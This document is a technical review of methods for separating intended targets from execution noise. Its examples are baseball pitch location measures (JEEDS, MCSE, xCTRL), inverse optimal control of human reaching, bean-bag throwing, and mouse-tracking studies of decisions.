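JEEDS requires the value of every location to the pitcher, which depends on the batter, the type of pitch and the state of the game. Archibald and Nieves-Rivera took these values from OptimusPitch, a model that predicts the expected utility of a fully described pitch against a particular batter. For each pitch in their data, they kept the speed, spin and other details fixed and used the model to evaluate every location on a half-inch grid. As in darts, they averaged these values over a round Gaussian with standard deviation σ to get V(t, σ). The best target varies with σ until σ reaches about a foot, after which it generally stays near the middle of the zone.

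Archibald and Nieves-Rivera selected the ten pitchers with the fewest walks per inning in the 2021 season (0.08 to 0.16) and the ten with the most (0.56 to 0.74). For each pitcher, they used up to 1,000 of the most recent fastballs of each type. JEEDS had no information about walks, but its estimates of σ separated the two groups perfectly, ranging from 7.7 to 8.8 inches for the low-walk group and from 9.0 to 11.6 inches for the high-walk group.

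A random ranking would separate the groups this well only about once in 185,000 tries, so the estimates clearly contain some information about accuracy. But the test is easy because it leaves out the pitchers between the two extremes, and even then the closest estimates from the two groups differ by only a quarter of an inch. Walks are also an imperfect measure of accuracy, because they depend partly on where a pitcher aims.

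The result doesn't show a benefit from estimating σ and λ together, either. The OR method, which assumes that everyone aims perfectly, also separated the groups without error, while AXE misclassified two pitchers from each group. In the darts simulations, JEEDS had its largest advantage with players who chose badly. Professional pitchers may choose too well for this advantage to appear.

The JEEDS estimates of λ are consistent with that explanation. They range from 86.1% to 98.5% when expressed as rationality percentages, where 100% is a perfect choice of targets. Surprisingly, six of the ten highest scores belong to pitchers in the high-walk group. These pitchers may have an easier decision, because the best target for an inaccurate pitcher is usually near the middle. The ranking may also be unreliable, since high execution noise made λ hard to recover in the simulations. Archibald and Nieves-Rivera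 conclude only that none of the 20 pitchers seems to struggle to choose targets.

Pitchers, unlike darts players, also need to be unpredictable, because a batter who knows where the next pitch is going has a better chance of hitting it. Douglas and colleagues therefore model the contest as a game in which the pitcher's best strategy generally involves some randomness. JEEDS has no term for deliberate variety, so if a pitcher mixes good and apparently worse targets to stay unpredictable, the observer may mistake the variety for decision noise, or for execution noise if the targets are close together.

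JEEDS also assumes that pitchers know their own accuracy. In *Separating Intent from Execution*, Ludwig, Brill and Wyner (2025) simulated a pitcher who had a σ of 4 inches but chose targets suited to a different σ. Overconfidence led to more runs than underconfidence, because an overconfident pitcher aims at the corners, misses, and gives up more walks and hits. In the pointing task with circles, by contrast, people who overestimated their scatter lost the most.

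### The same pitchers under a different noise model

MCSE, which lets the scatter be elongated or tilted, gives very different results. Nieves-Rivera and Archibald applied it and JEEDS to the fastballs of three low-walk and three high-walk pitchers from 2021. They calculated what percentage of each pitcher's fastballs would land in the strike zone if the pitcher aimed at its center.

| Pitcher | Walks per inning | JEEDS | MCSE |
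|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Martin | 0.09 | 63% | 95% |
| Jacob deGrom | 0.12 | 54% | 98% |
| Corey Kluber | 0.13 | 42% | 90% |
| Tucker Davidson | 0.67 | 47% | 95% |
| Jake Diekman | 0.74 | 46% | 63% |
| Tanner Scott | 0.74 | 41% | 90% |

The difference for deGrom is too large for shape alone to explain. If 98% of centrally aimed pitches land in a zone 17 inches wide, their horizontal standard deviation can't be more than about 3.7 inches. The JEEDS estimate in this comparison corresponds to 8.7 inches in every direction. Since both methods used the same landing points, any scatter that is not execution error under MCSE must come from the choice of target. Under MCSE, deGrom therefore aimed at a wider variety of places than under JEEDS, and his pitches landed closer to their targets.

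The walk rates don't show which method estimates accuracy better. MCSE rates Davidson and Scott as at least as accurate as Kluber, although they walked more than five times as many batters per inning. That would be possible if they often aimed outside the strike zone, but it seems unlikely. JEEDS's estimate for Kluber is also doubtful, since it rates him as less accurate than Davidson and Diekman. Nieves-Rivera and Archibald say they can't tell which method is closer to the truth, because nobody knows the pitchers' real error distributions.

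### Inferring targets from habit

Both methods rely on a model of what pitchers ought to want. Ludwig and colleagues avoid this with a measure called xCTRL, which infers a pitcher's targets from where the pitcher's throws usually go. They designed it partly in response to Location+, an existing measure that compares each pitch with league-wide expectations for that pitch type and count (the current number of balls and strikes). A pitcher with an unusual but effective strategy can score badly on Location+ while hitting every target.

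For each combination of pitcher, season, type of pitch and left- or right-handed batter, xCTRL describes the landing points as a mixture of Gaussian clusters:

P(x) = Σ wₖ × Normal(x; μₖ, Σₖ), summed over k.

Each cluster stands for one of the pitcher's usual targets. It has a center μₖ, a covariance Σₖ and a weight wₖ, which is the share of pitches aimed there. The formula resembles the two-level likelihood, but the weights replace the softmax, so it has no reward function and no λ. Ludwig and colleagues require at least 250 pitches for each mixture. They typically try one to six clusters and keep the number that best predicts pitches left out of the fitting.

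After a pitch lands at x, Bayes' rule gives the probability pₖ that the pitcher was aiming at cluster k. The score for the pitch is its average distance from the centers, weighted by those probabilities:

score(x) = Σ pₖ × |x − μₖ|.

In one example, Max Fried threw a fastball low and away from a right-handed batter. Fried had three usual targets in this situation, and the pitch landed 8.40, 17.82 and 11.33 inches from their centers. Their probabilities were 0.90, 0.01 and 0.09, so the score was

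0.90 × 8.40 + 0.01 × 17.82 + 0.09 × 11.33 = 8.76 inches.

For fastballs thrown by starting pitchers from 2021 to 2023, season-average xCTRL ranged from 7.05 inches for Kevin Gausman to 10.70 inches for Mitch Keller. Pitchers' xCTRL scores had a correlation of 0.65 from one season to the next, compared with 0.48 for Location+. With only 53 pairs of seasons, however, the 95% confidence intervals overlap (about 0.46 to 0.78 for xCTRL and 0.24 to 0.66 for Location+). xCTRL also predicted how many innings a pitcher would throw in a season after controlling for pitch quality, whereas Location+ did not.

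These are useful properties in a statistic, but they don't show that xCTRL finds the right targets, because a habit can be as stable as a skill. If a pitcher likes to vary the height of outside fastballs, for example, this preference could add a similar amount to the pitcher's score every year.

### Does xCTRL separate intent from execution?

Ludwig and colleagues interpret a cluster's covariance as the shape of a target region, because pitchers don't aim at a single precise point. A tall, narrow cluster on the outside edge would mean that the pitcher wanted the ball outside and cared less about its height. But the score counts the whole distance from the cluster's center as error, so a pitch near the top of that cluster is scored as a bad miss even though it is within the intended region under their interpretation.

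The problem is more serious for season averages. If the mixture fits the data well, pitches land at x with density P(x), which is also the denominator in Bayes' rule. When we average the score over all pitches, the two cancel:

average score = Σ wₖ × (average distance of cluster k's pitches from μₖ).

The probabilities pₖ no longer appear. They affect the score of a single pitch, but a pitcher's average over the season depends only on how large the clusters are, which Ludwig and colleagues interpret as the breadth of the pitcher's targets.

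As in the earlier example with a single goal, we cannot separate variation in aim from execution noise using landing points alone. Suppose one pitcher always aims at the same point and has execution noise with a σ of 6 inches. Another has a σ of only 3.6 inches but deliberately varies the aim point, with a standard deviation of 4.8 inches in each direction. Since 3.6² + 4.8² = 6², both produce a round cluster with a standard deviation of 6 inches. The average distance from the center of such a cluster is about 1.25 standard deviations, or 7.5 inches for both pitchers. But the second pitcher misses the intended target by only 4.5 inches on average.

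xCTRL can also underestimate error, because it treats any consistent pattern as intentional. Suppose a pitcher always aims low and away but releases the ball slightly too early on a fifth of pitches, which arrive about 20 inches too high. The best-fitting mixture will probably have a second cluster up there. The pitcher then gets credit for hitting a high target, when in fact every one of those pitches was a mistake.

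A pitcher's target can also change with the count. Ludwig and colleagues found that Zack Wheeler kept fastballs safely within the zone early in the count or when behind, but often threw them up and away when ahead. In a mixture fitted to all counts together, these changes can add clusters or widen existing ones. Fitting each count separately would avoid this, but it leaves too few pitches in each fit. When Ludwig and colleagues tried it, Joe Ryan fell from the top five to about average in one count, and they decided not to trust the results.

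Because xCTRL has no reward function, it can handle pitchers who deliberately vary their targets, as long as the targets are far enough apart to form separate clusters. But without a measure of how good each target is, it cannot estimate decision noise. If a pitcher often chose a terrible target, xCTRL would identify a cluster there like any other.

### Pitches at a declared target

One way to check these estimates is to ask pitchers to throw at a known target. Kawamura, Shinya and colleagues did this in *Pitching accuracy in professional, high school and junior high school pitchers* (2015). Five Japanese professionals each threw 20 fastballs and 10 breaking balls (pitches that curve) at a mitt. An ellipse containing 90% of their pitches had radii of about 27 and 50 cm. If these are distances from the center to the edge, the standard deviations were about 5 inches along the short axis and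 9 along the long one.

In *Influence of Release Parameters on Pitch Location in Skilled Baseball Pitching* (Kusafuka, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2020), seven skilled pitchers, one of them a former professional, threw 30 fastballs at a catcher's mitt. The standard deviations of pitch location ranged from 4 to 14 inches horizontally and from 8 to 17 inches vertically. Six of the seven pitchers had more vertical than horizontal scatter.

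Part of the reason is physical. In a simulation of the ball's flight, changing the vertical release angle by one degree moved the pitch about 30 cm (12 inches) up or down, and changing the horizontal angle by one degree moved it about the same distance sideways. Changing the speed by 1 meter per second moved the pitch about 20 cm vertically but had little effect sideways. Errors in speed therefore add mainly to the vertical scatter. The round Gaussian in JEEDS can't represent this extra vertical scatter, while most of the distributions MCSE estimated were taller than wide.

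To compare the size of the scatter on a common scale, the table converts each estimate to the standard deviation of a round Gaussian that covers the same area. This ignores any tilt in the data from Kusafuka and colleagues. For xCTRL, the table divides the average distance by 1.25.

| Estimate | Pitchers | Equivalent standard deviation (inches) |
|---|---|---|
| JEEDS | 20 from the 2021 season | 7.7–11.6 |
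| MCSE | 6 from the 2021 season | 3.9–7.5 |
| xCTRL | Starting pitchers, 2021–2023 | 5.6–8.5 |
| Declared target, Kawamura and colleagues | 5 professionals | 6.7 (group average) |
| Declared target, Kusafuka and colleagues | 7 skilled pitchers | 6.5–12.0 |

If Major League pitchers are about as accurate as the Japanese professionals, the MCSE estimates look too low. Five of the six are smaller than 6.7 inches, including those for Davidson and Scott, who were among the pitchers with the most walks in the league. The JEEDS estimates seem too high, since even the most accurate pitchers have more scatter than the Japanese group. The xCTRL estimates are the most plausible in size, but this could be partly luck, because counting varied aims as error raises the estimates and counting habitual misses as targets lowers them.

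The comparison is rough. The professional average comes from five people throwing at a fixed mitt, and a third of their pitches were breaking balls. Major League pitchers also face a batter, and throwing harder may add signal-dependent noise.

In real games, the target is closest to being known when the count reaches three balls and no strikes. The pitcher badly needs a strike, so Douglas and colleagues assume that each pitcher aims at the same part of the zone on every such pitch. For the most common type of fastball, they report variances of 0.45 to 0.55 horizontally and 0.55 to 0.67 vertically. If these are in square feet, they correspond to a round Gaussian with a standard deviation of about 8.5 to 9.3 inches. This spread includes any variation in where the pitchers aimed, so their execution noise was probably lower. This too suggests that JEEDS, with estimates of up to 11.6 inches, attributes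 too much of the scatter to execution.

### Records of the intended location

The catcher, who crouches behind the plate, often holds up a glove as a target, which gives further evidence of where the pitcher was aiming. A tracking system called COMMANDf/x measured how far pitches landed from the glove. FanGraphs' *Why We Still Don't Have a Great Command Metric* reports that the average miss was 13 inches, and that most of the catchers and pitchers who were told this figure disagreed with it.

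They may have had good reason, because the glove isn't always the target. FanGraphs' *Introducing the Kirby Index* explains that a catcher may gesture toward the intended spot and then set up in the middle, or hold the glove below the zone until the ball is on its way. Marquee Sports Network's *intended zone primer* gives high fastballs as a common example, since catchers rarely stand up to show a glove at the top of the zone. Its statistic uses an "intended zone" instead of the glove, and starting pitchers hit that zone or came within two baseballs' width of it (about 6 inches) on 58% of pitches.

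The estimated noise depends heavily on the choice of target. For a round Gaussian, an average miss of 13 inches means a σ of about 10.4 inches. If the intended zone were a single point, landing within 6 inches of it 58% of the time would mean a σ of about 4.6 inches.

A newer dataset, OpenCommand, estimates the intended location from the catcher's setup and camera tracking. FanGraphs' *Cutters and Command* uses it to rank pitchers in the 2026 season by accuracy with the cutter, a type of fastball. Aaron Nola was among the ten most accurate, with an average miss of 7.33 inches, and Ryne Nelson was among the ten least accurate, with 10.15 inches. Their xCTRL scores for fastballs were close to these figures, at 7.24 inches for Nola in 2021 and 10.57 inches for Nelson in 2023. This agreement is encouraging for xCTRL, but it covers only two pitchers and compares different seasons and types of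 pitch.

Japanese professional baseball has a much larger record of intentions. Nakahara, Takeda and Fujii (2022), in *Pitching strategy evaluation via stratified analysis using propensity score*, used 1.59 million pitches from 2014 to 2019, for which observers recorded by hand where the catcher asked for each pitch. The request is not quite the same as the pitcher's intention, but it comes before the throw, so execution noise can't affect it.

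Nakahara and colleagues studied whether it is better to aim fastballs at the side of the plate nearer the batter or the side farther away. Grouping pitches by where they landed would have been misleading, because a pitch aimed at the near side that drifted over the middle and got hit would not have counted against aiming there. After adjusting for differences between the situations in which catchers ask for each side, they found that pitches aimed at the far side gave up fewer runs on average.

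A researcher could test JEEDS, MCSE and xCTRL directly on the same data by hiding the catchers' requests, using each method to infer the target of every pitch, and measuring how far the inferred targets were from the requested ones. A natural baseline would be to guess the pitcher's most common target every time.

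## Continuous reaching: recovering costs with a model of sensorimotor noise

A reach can be recorded along its whole path, whereas an observer of a dart throw or a pitch usually has only the landing point. In a laboratory, the experimenter usually also knows the target, because the person was told where to reach, but doesn't know how the person weighs the cost of an imprecise finish against the cost of effort. Schultheis and colleagues developed a method for inferring these costs from recorded movements, using a model in which motor noise and sensory noise both grow with the size of the signal.

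### The person's problem

The limb in the model follows the linear equation given earlier, in which the next state depends on the current state, the command and the motor noise. The person can't see the state exactly. At each step, their senses supply

yₙ = Hxₙ + noise,

where xₙ is the true state of the limb (its position, velocity and so on) and H describes which parts of the state the senses measure. Some of this noise grows with the quantity sensed, in line with Weber's law, the finding that people judge large quantities less precisely than small ones.

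The person turns these observations into an estimate x̂ of the state and bases each command on the estimate:

x̂ₙ₊₁ = Ax̂ₙ + Buₙ + K(yₙ − Hx̂ₙ)

uₙ = −Lx̂ₙ.

The first equation is a filter. It predicts the next state, then corrects the prediction using the difference between what the person sensed and what they expected to sense. The matrix K sets the size of that correction, and L sets how strongly the person responds to the estimated state.

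The person chooses K and L to make the expected cost as small as possible. For a reach along one dimension, the cost is

(p − p*)² + (v × final speed)² + (f × final force)² + r × (average squared command),

where p is the final position and p* is the target. The observer wants to know v, f and r. If v = 0.2, for example, the person minds a final speed of 1 unit as much as stopping 0.2 units from the target.

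Multiplying the whole cost by 10 would not change the best movement, so an observer can infer only relative costs. Here the scatter comes from separate noise terms, whereas in a Boltzmann model the scale of the cost sets it.

If neither kind of noise depended on the size of the signal, the person could work out the best K and the best L separately. Signal-dependent noise links them, because a large command makes the next state harder to predict and so changes how much the person should rely on their senses. Schultheis and colleagues use an approximate method that Emanuel Todorov published in 2005. It alternates between improving L with K fixed and improving K with L fixed.

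### How noise can look like effort

A one-step movement shows why the type of noise matters for inferring costs. Suppose a person moves toward a target 10 cm away with a single command u. The hand travels a distance u plus an error with standard deviation ku. The cost is the squared distance from the target plus ru² for effort, so its expected value is

(u − 10)² + k²u² + ru²,

and the best command is

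u = 10 / (1 + k² + r).

Noise and effort reduce the best command in the same way, since a larger command takes more effort and brings a larger expected error. With k = 0.2 and r = 0.01, the best command is about 9.5 cm. An observer who believes the noise is constant will attribute the whole shortfall to effort and infer that r = 0.05, five times its true value. Telling this observer how large the scatter is doesn't help, because constant noise would add the same expected cost to every command and leave the best one unchanged.

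An observer who knows that the noise grows with the command can subtract k² from 0.05 to find r. This requires an accurate value of k. If the observer thinks k is 0.21 instead of 0.2, the estimate of r falls to about 0.006, which is 40% too low.

In *Inverse Stochastic Optimal Control for Linear-Quadratic Gaussian and Linear-Quadratic Sensorimotor Control Models*, Karg, Stoll and colleagues (2022) show that the same distinction holds for whole movements. In a linear model with constant noise, the costs alone determine the average movement, but with signal-dependent noise, the average also depends on the noise. An observer therefore needs the right noise model even to explain the average movement.

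### The observer's problem

To score a candidate set of costs, the observer first solves the person's problem for those costs, which gives K and L. The observer then has to predict each recorded state from the ones before it, but the person's commands depend on their belief x̂, which the observer can't see. In the method of Schultheis and colleagues, the observer therefore maintains a Gaussian distribution over x̂ and updates it at every step.

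Suppose the target is at 0 and the hand is 10 cm away. The observer thinks the person's estimate of this distance is 10 cm, with a standard deviation of 1 cm. Under the candidate costs, L is 0.5, so the person tries to halve the distance they estimate, and k is again 0.2. The observer therefore predicts the hand will move to 5 cm. Uncertainty about the person's estimate contributes 0.5² × 1² = 0.25 to the variance of this prediction, and motor noise contributes 0.2² × (5² + 0.25) = 1.01, for a total of 1.26.

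If the hand moves to 4 cm, the step's contribution to the likelihood is the density at 4 of a Gaussian with mean 5 and variance 1.26, which is 0.24. The hand went 1 cm farther than predicted, either because the person thought the target was farther away or because of motor noise. The observer's uncertainty about the person's estimate, x̂, accounts for a fifth of the variance, so the observer attributes 0.2 cm of the extra movement to that estimate. The estimate was therefore probably about 10.4 cm. The observer uses the filter equation to carry this revised belief to the next step.

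Someone who minded effort less might have L = 0.6. The observer would then have predicted a move to 4 cm, and the density there would have been 0.30. The difference between 0.24 and 0.30 on one step is only weak evidence for the lower effort cost, but the observer multiplies the densities over every step of every reach. A program then searches for the costs that maximize this product, solving the person's problem again for each candidate.

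Multiplying a Gaussian motor error by an uncertain command gives a distribution that isn't Gaussian, so Schultheis and colleagues approximate it with a Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance. They compared this approximation with 10,000 simulated reaches and found a divergence of 0.0016, measured as half the Jeffreys divergence averaged over time. A model with constant noise of the same average size had a divergence of 6.05, largely because it predicted too much scatter early in the reach.

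### How well the method recovers costs

Schultheis and colleagues simulated reaches with known costs and tried to recover the costs from 100 reaches at a time, using a wide range of values for v, f and r. The root mean squared errors in the logarithms of the costs were 0.024 for r, 0.021 for v and 0.031 for f. If these are natural logarithms, the estimates were typically within about 3% of the true values.

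They then repeated the inference with two simpler models. Without signal-dependent noise, the average error rose from 0.027 to 1.766, which would mean a typical estimate was wrong by a factor of almost 6. The second model had constant noise set to the average level in the simulated reaches, which an experimenter would not normally know. Its error was 0.702, or a factor of about 2. As in the one-step example, a model with the right amount of scatter still gave inaccurate estimates.

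Recording only the hand's position made some costs much harder to estimate, with an error of 0.04 for r but 0.11 for v and 0.26 for f. Reaches simulated with the inaccurate estimates followed nearly the same paths as the originals, so Schultheis and colleagues suspect that position alone leaves these costs ambiguous. They also tested the method on a model of rapid eye movements and on 2,000 randomly generated control problems, and the estimates were generally close to the true costs.

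In all these tests, the simulated person followed the model exactly, and the observer using the full method knew the noise levels. The comparison with simpler models shows the effect of assuming the wrong kind of noise. Schultheis and colleagues did not test an observer who assumes the right kind but gets its level slightly wrong, which is more likely in practice. Nagamori and colleagues' doubts about transferring noise levels between tasks apply here too.

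The only real movements came from a rhesus monkey, which earned rewards by reaching outward from a central position and holding its hand on a target. Schultheis and colleagues used the horizontal part of its reaches to the target on the right and treated velocity and acceleration as hidden. Simulations with the fitted costs closely resembled the recorded reaches. The model can therefore describe such movements, but the monkey's true costs are unknown, so this match doesn't show that the fitted costs are correct. Schultheis and colleagues did not fit the simpler models to these reaches, so the evidence for the advantage of signal-dependent noise comes only from the simulations.

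### Where decision noise would go

The model has no equivalent of λ. The person always issues the best command for their current estimate, so two reaches can differ only because of noise in the senses, the estimate or the muscles.

A person may aim at a slightly different point on each reach, even though the experimenter asked them to aim for the center. If the model's noise levels are fixed, only the costs can account for the extra scatter. The fitted cost of effort might be high, for example, because someone who wants to save effort makes weaker corrections near the end of a reach. The observer would then conclude that the person cares little about precision, as the single-noise observer did about people with shaky hands. If the observer also estimates the noise levels, the varying aim may instead inflate the estimate of motor or sensory noise.

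The model also assumes a single, known target, so it can't represent a choice between two cups. In principle, an observer could calculate the model's likelihood for each cup and use the results in the two-level formula for trajectories. Schultheis and colleagues' comparison instead tests whether execution noise needs a realistic structure.

### Allowing random commands

A later method from the same group comes closer to including both kinds of noise. *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty* extends the approach to nonlinear movements, such as those of an arm with a shoulder and an elbow, where the hand's position is not a linear function of the joint angles. The method replaces the nonlinear model with a linear approximation around the path the person took. The observer can then score each candidate quickly, because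 it no longer has to search for the best path each time.

The method can estimate the noise levels along with the costs. It also allows the person's commands to follow the maximum-entropy (step-by-step Boltzmann) policy, in addition to the motor noise. When the person can see the state exactly, the variances from these two sources add up. In a simplified version with one command of average size u, the variance of the movement is

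q + k²u²,

where q is the variance of the random choice of command. If q = 0.5 and k = 0.1, the variance is 0.75 for u = 5 and 1.5 for u = 10. An observer could therefore recover both q and k by comparing small and large commands, provided that q stays the same. However, any motor noise that does not grow with the command would also be part of the 0.5, so calling all of it decision noise would be a mistake.

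The experiments estimated the cost of effort, the cost of final speed, the level of motor noise and the level of sensory noise. They did not estimate the strength of the random policy, so they did not examine this separation. The policy's randomness also differs from choosing the wrong cup, because it varies each command around the best one without changing the goal.

The researchers compared their method with a maximum-entropy model that assumes the person sees the true state. For each task, they simulated 50 movements with each of 100 sets of parameters. The table gives the median error as a percentage of the true value.

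| Task | New method | Maximum-entropy model |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching with a two-joint arm | 11% | 93% |
| Moving to a target while sensing its distance and direction | 31% | 199% |
| Swinging a pendulum upright | 12% | 221% |
| Moving a cart while balancing a pole on it | 41% | 382% |

This is the closest this line of work comes to a comparison with a single-noise model, but the comparison is imperfect. The maximum-entropy model also had a motor-noise parameter. To use it, the researchers had to estimate the hidden commands, which they did by finding the command that would best explain each movement if there were no motor noise. Random errors in the movement were therefore likely to end up in the estimated commands, although the model still estimated noise poorly when the researchers supplied the true commands. The percentages also combine errors in costs with errors in noise levels, where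 the maximum-entropy model was weakest, so they probably overstate the new method's advantage in estimating costs.

### Seeking information or liking the light

Sensory noise can also affect where people choose to go. Suppose someone has to reach a target in a dark part of a room and can judge their position better near a light. They may walk to the light first to find out where they are, then turn back toward the target. An observer could easily mistake this for a preference for being near the light.

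*Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty* tests whether its method can tell these explanations apart. In the simulated task, the noise in the person's sense of position has a standard deviation of σ times their horizontal distance from the light. A second parameter, c, measures how much they dislike being away from the light, apart from the effect on their sense of position. The main example has σ = 0.2 and c = 0, so the person visits the light only for information. The new method correctly attributed the detour to sensory noise, whereas the maximum-entropy model inferred a preference for the side of the room with the light.

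The results were less favorable to the new method in a larger test, in which the researchers simulated 100 sets of parameters with both σ and c between 0.01 and 1. The new method estimated c about as well as the maximum-entropy model did, but it was less accurate about the target's position. Its clear advantage was that it could estimate σ, which the maximum-entropy model could not.

One reason may be that c often has little effect on behavior. In another simulation, a person who already went to the light for information took almost the same path when they were also given a liking for the light. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could give the person accurate information about their position everywhere in the room. Someone who wanted only the information would then go straight to the target, while someone who liked the light would still make the detour.

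### Estimating costs and noise together

Karg and colleagues tried to estimate all the costs and noise levels in a linear model of reaching at once. They simulated a hand moving 10 cm sideways and 10 cm forward in about 0.4 seconds, and assumed that the observer could measure its position and velocity. Their algorithm searches for parameters that reproduce the average movement and its variance at each moment.

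The fitted movements matched the originals almost perfectly. On a measure of fit where 100% is a perfect match, every average and variance scored at least 99.6%, except the variance of the sideways velocity, which scored 96.5%. The estimate of signal-dependent motor noise was within 3% of its true value. But many other parameter estimates were wrong. Relative to the cost of missing the target sideways, the estimated cost of effort was off by 41%, and the estimated cost of final sideways speed was about five times too high. The estimated constant noise in the person's sense of position was more than 500 times its true value.

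Karg and colleagues gave the algorithm the exact averages and variances that the true parameters produce, so more data would not have fixed these errors. The search may have stopped before reaching the best fit, but they also point out that sensory noise barely affects the measured movement, because the person's filter compensates for much of it. A good match to someone's movements is therefore poor evidence that the inferred costs are right.

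Their algorithm also compares only the variance at each moment. It ignores how an error at one moment carries over to the next, which depends on how strongly the person corrects errors. The likelihood that Schultheis and colleagues use includes this information, so it might separate the parameters better, but Karg and colleagues did not compare the two approaches.

The search took almost 20 hours. Karg, Hess and colleagues (2023), in *Bi-Level-Based Inverse Stochastic Optimal Control*, introduced an algorithm that was nearly 33 times faster in a simulated example, and proved that it converges to the best fit. Other parameters may still fit equally well. *Study on Human-Variability-Respecting Optimal Control Affecting Human Interaction Experience* (2024) applied this approach to recorded human movements and used the estimated costs and noise levels to design an automatic controller that works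 alongside a person and can either preserve or reduce the natural variability of their movements.

Other researchers have continued to work on related problems. *Inferring System and Optimal Control Parameters of Closed-Loop Systems from Partial Observations* (2025) treats both the system's dynamics and the controller's parameters as unknown. *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems* (2026) studies estimators that approach the true values as data grows, even when the observations are noisy. *Stochastic Optimal Feedforward-Feedback Control for Partially Observable Sensorimotor Systems* (2026) models the person's control of movement as a combination of commands planned in advance and feedback.

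### Expectations, effort and sensory noise

The trade-offs between parameters are easier to see in a task with one response per trial, such as throwing a bean bag a certain distance. In Straub and colleagues' model of this kind of task, the response depends on what the person expects, how well they see, how precisely they move and what they find costly.

In their model, the person expects distances around μ₀, with a spread of σ₀, and senses the true distance s as m, with noise σ. They aim for a distance a, and the actual throw r varies around a with noise σᵣ. All three spreads are on a logarithmic scale, so errors grow in proportion to distance. In one version, the cost is

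β(s − r)² + (1 − β)r²,

where a lower β means that the person minds effort more. The best aim then satisfies

ln a = ln β + w ln μ₀ + (1 − w) ln m + σₚ²/2 − 3σᵣ²/2,

where w = σ²/(σ² + σ₀²) is the weight on expectation and σₚ² is the variance of the person's belief about the distance after seeing the target.

The last term shows how motor noise affects the person's decision. Because errors are proportional to distance, someone with σᵣ = 0.25 should aim about 9% shorter than someone with a perfectly steady arm. An observer who left motor noise out of their model of the person's decision could mistake this for a dislike of effort and infer β = 0.91 instead of 1.

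The formula also explains why effort and expectation are hard to separate. At a single level of visual uncertainty, w is constant, so β and μ₀ affect the aim only through the sum ln β + w ln μ₀. Take a person with β = 0.9, μ₀ = 1.5 and σ₀ = 0.2. If σ = 0.2, then w = 0.5, and they aim exactly like someone who doesn't mind effort (β = 1) but expects distances of around 1.2.

If the target is easier to see and σ falls to 0.1, w falls to 0.2. Both people rely less on their expectations, and the second aims about 6.5% farther than the first. With σᵣ = 0.15, individual throws scatter by about 17%, so the average of 45 throws has a standard error of about 2.5%, which is small enough to distinguish the two people reasonably well. The simulation described earlier used these settings, with its two levels of visual uncertainty.

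Two other parameters, σ₀ and σ, also trade off, because w depends only on their ratio. Someone who sees poorly and has vague expectations gives the same weight to each as someone who sees well and has precise expectations. The scatter of the throws doesn't settle the matter, since its variance on the logarithmic scale is

(1 − w)²σ² + σᵣ²,

and an observer could explain a given total with more sensory noise and less motor noise. The constant terms in the formula for ln a provide some further information, but their effects are small. Straub and colleagues therefore fixed σ at its true value when testing their method, which corresponds to measuring a person's vision in a separate experiment.

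Most cost functions don't give a simple formula for the best aim, and calculating it numerically for every candidate set of parameters would be too slow. Straub and colleagues instead train a neural network to produce the best aim for any combination of parameters in a wide range. They call the method amortized because the training happens once, in advance. Training took 10 minutes, and drawing 20,000 samples from the probability distribution over a person's parameters then took about 10 seconds. In cases where an exact formula existed, using the network recovered the parameters of simulated people as accurately as using the formula.

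Straub and colleagues also fitted the model to data from people. One participant threw bean bags at targets between 0.9 and 3.4 m away, and tended to throw too far at near targets and not far enough at distant ones. In the model, this bias came from a pull toward the distance the person expected, which it estimated to be close to the actual average of 2.15 m. A cost function that treats overshooting and undershooting differently fitted slightly better than the alternatives, but there was no known cost to check it against. The model assumes that this person always chose the best aim for the distance they sensed, so any inconsistency in deciding how hard to throw would most likely have been counted as motor noise.

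## Reaching for one of two objects: how much of the curve is indecision

Studies of people choosing between two objects risk counting motor noise as indecision, the opposite of the bean-bag model's mistake. Hands follow curved paths even when there is nothing to decide, but researchers commonly take a bend toward the object the person ends up rejecting as a sign that the person was still undecided.

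### The path as a trace of the decision

Most of this research uses a computer mouse. A person clicks a start button at the bottom of the screen, receives some information and moves the cursor to one of two answers in the upper corners. *Online mouse cursor trajectories distinguish phonological activation by linguistic and nonlinguistic sounds* describes an influential experiment by Spivey and colleagues, in which people who heard "candle" took a less direct path to its picture if the screen also showed candy than if it showed a jacket. *Movement tracking of psychological processes* (Wulff, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) explains that the method assumes a person's current preference influences the movement, for example its angle or speed.

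Some models make this link exact. In a diffusion model, the evidence x for one option over the other starts near zero and changes from moment to moment,

x(t + Δt) = x(t) + vΔt + random error,

until it reaches a threshold for one of the options. The drift rate v is high for easy decisions and low for hard ones. Lepora and Pezzulo (2015), in *Embodied Choice*, used a model of this kind in which the hand's sideways position partly follows x. They also let the movement influence the decision, since a hand that is already close to one answer commits the person to it. If the hand really does follow x, an observer can read the state of the decision from the path.

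The evidence for this often comes from average paths, which can be misleading. Suppose one object is 15 cm to the left of the midline and another is 15 cm to the right, and a person favors the right one by 80 to 20. If the person blends the two movements in these proportions, every reach starts toward a point 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 15 = 9 cm to the right. If the person instead picks one object each time, as in the two-level model, 80% of reaches start toward the right object and 20% toward the left. The average is again 9 cm to the right, although no single reach starts toward that point.

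Wulff and colleagues found a pattern closer to the second case when they analyzed data from 60 people who classified animals. Some of the animals were atypical of their class, such as the whale, which people had to classify as a mammal or a fish. The average path bent more toward the wrong answer for atypical animals than for typical ones, but gently curved paths were no more common (12% versus 16%). The main difference was in changes of mind, in which the cursor headed for one answer and then turned to the other. These made up 37% of paths for atypical animals and 16% for typical ones. The proportions also depend on the equipment, since slower mouse settings produce fewer abrupt changes of mind.

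### Measuring curvature without a choice

*Disentangling decision uncertainty and motor noise in curved movement trajectories* (Chapman and Ludwig, 2025) reports a direct measurement of how much a hand's path varies when the person has no choice to make, which none of the evidence above shows. Five right-handed women each made 600 reaches over five days, picking up wooden blocks from a table. The blocks stood 30 cm apart, each 25 cm from the hand's starting position. A screen hid them until the trial began, and a tone sounded if the person took more than 400 ms to start moving. This encouraged people to set off before they had fully decided.

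On 480 of the 600 trials, the person saw two blocks and was told to pick up either the brighter or the dimmer one. The brighter block was about 2.6 times as bright as the other in the easy condition and 1.4 times in the hard one. On the other 120 trials, the person picked up a single block. These single-block trials serve the same purpose as calibration trials with a known target, but for the shape of the path instead of its end point.

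Chapman and Ludwig measured curvature as the area between the hand's path and a straight line, after rescaling every reach to the same length. Area counted as positive on the side of the rejected block and negative on the other side. On average, reaches with an easy choice had only 0.002 more curvature than reaches to a single block, and reaches with a hard choice had 0.019 more than those with an easy choice.

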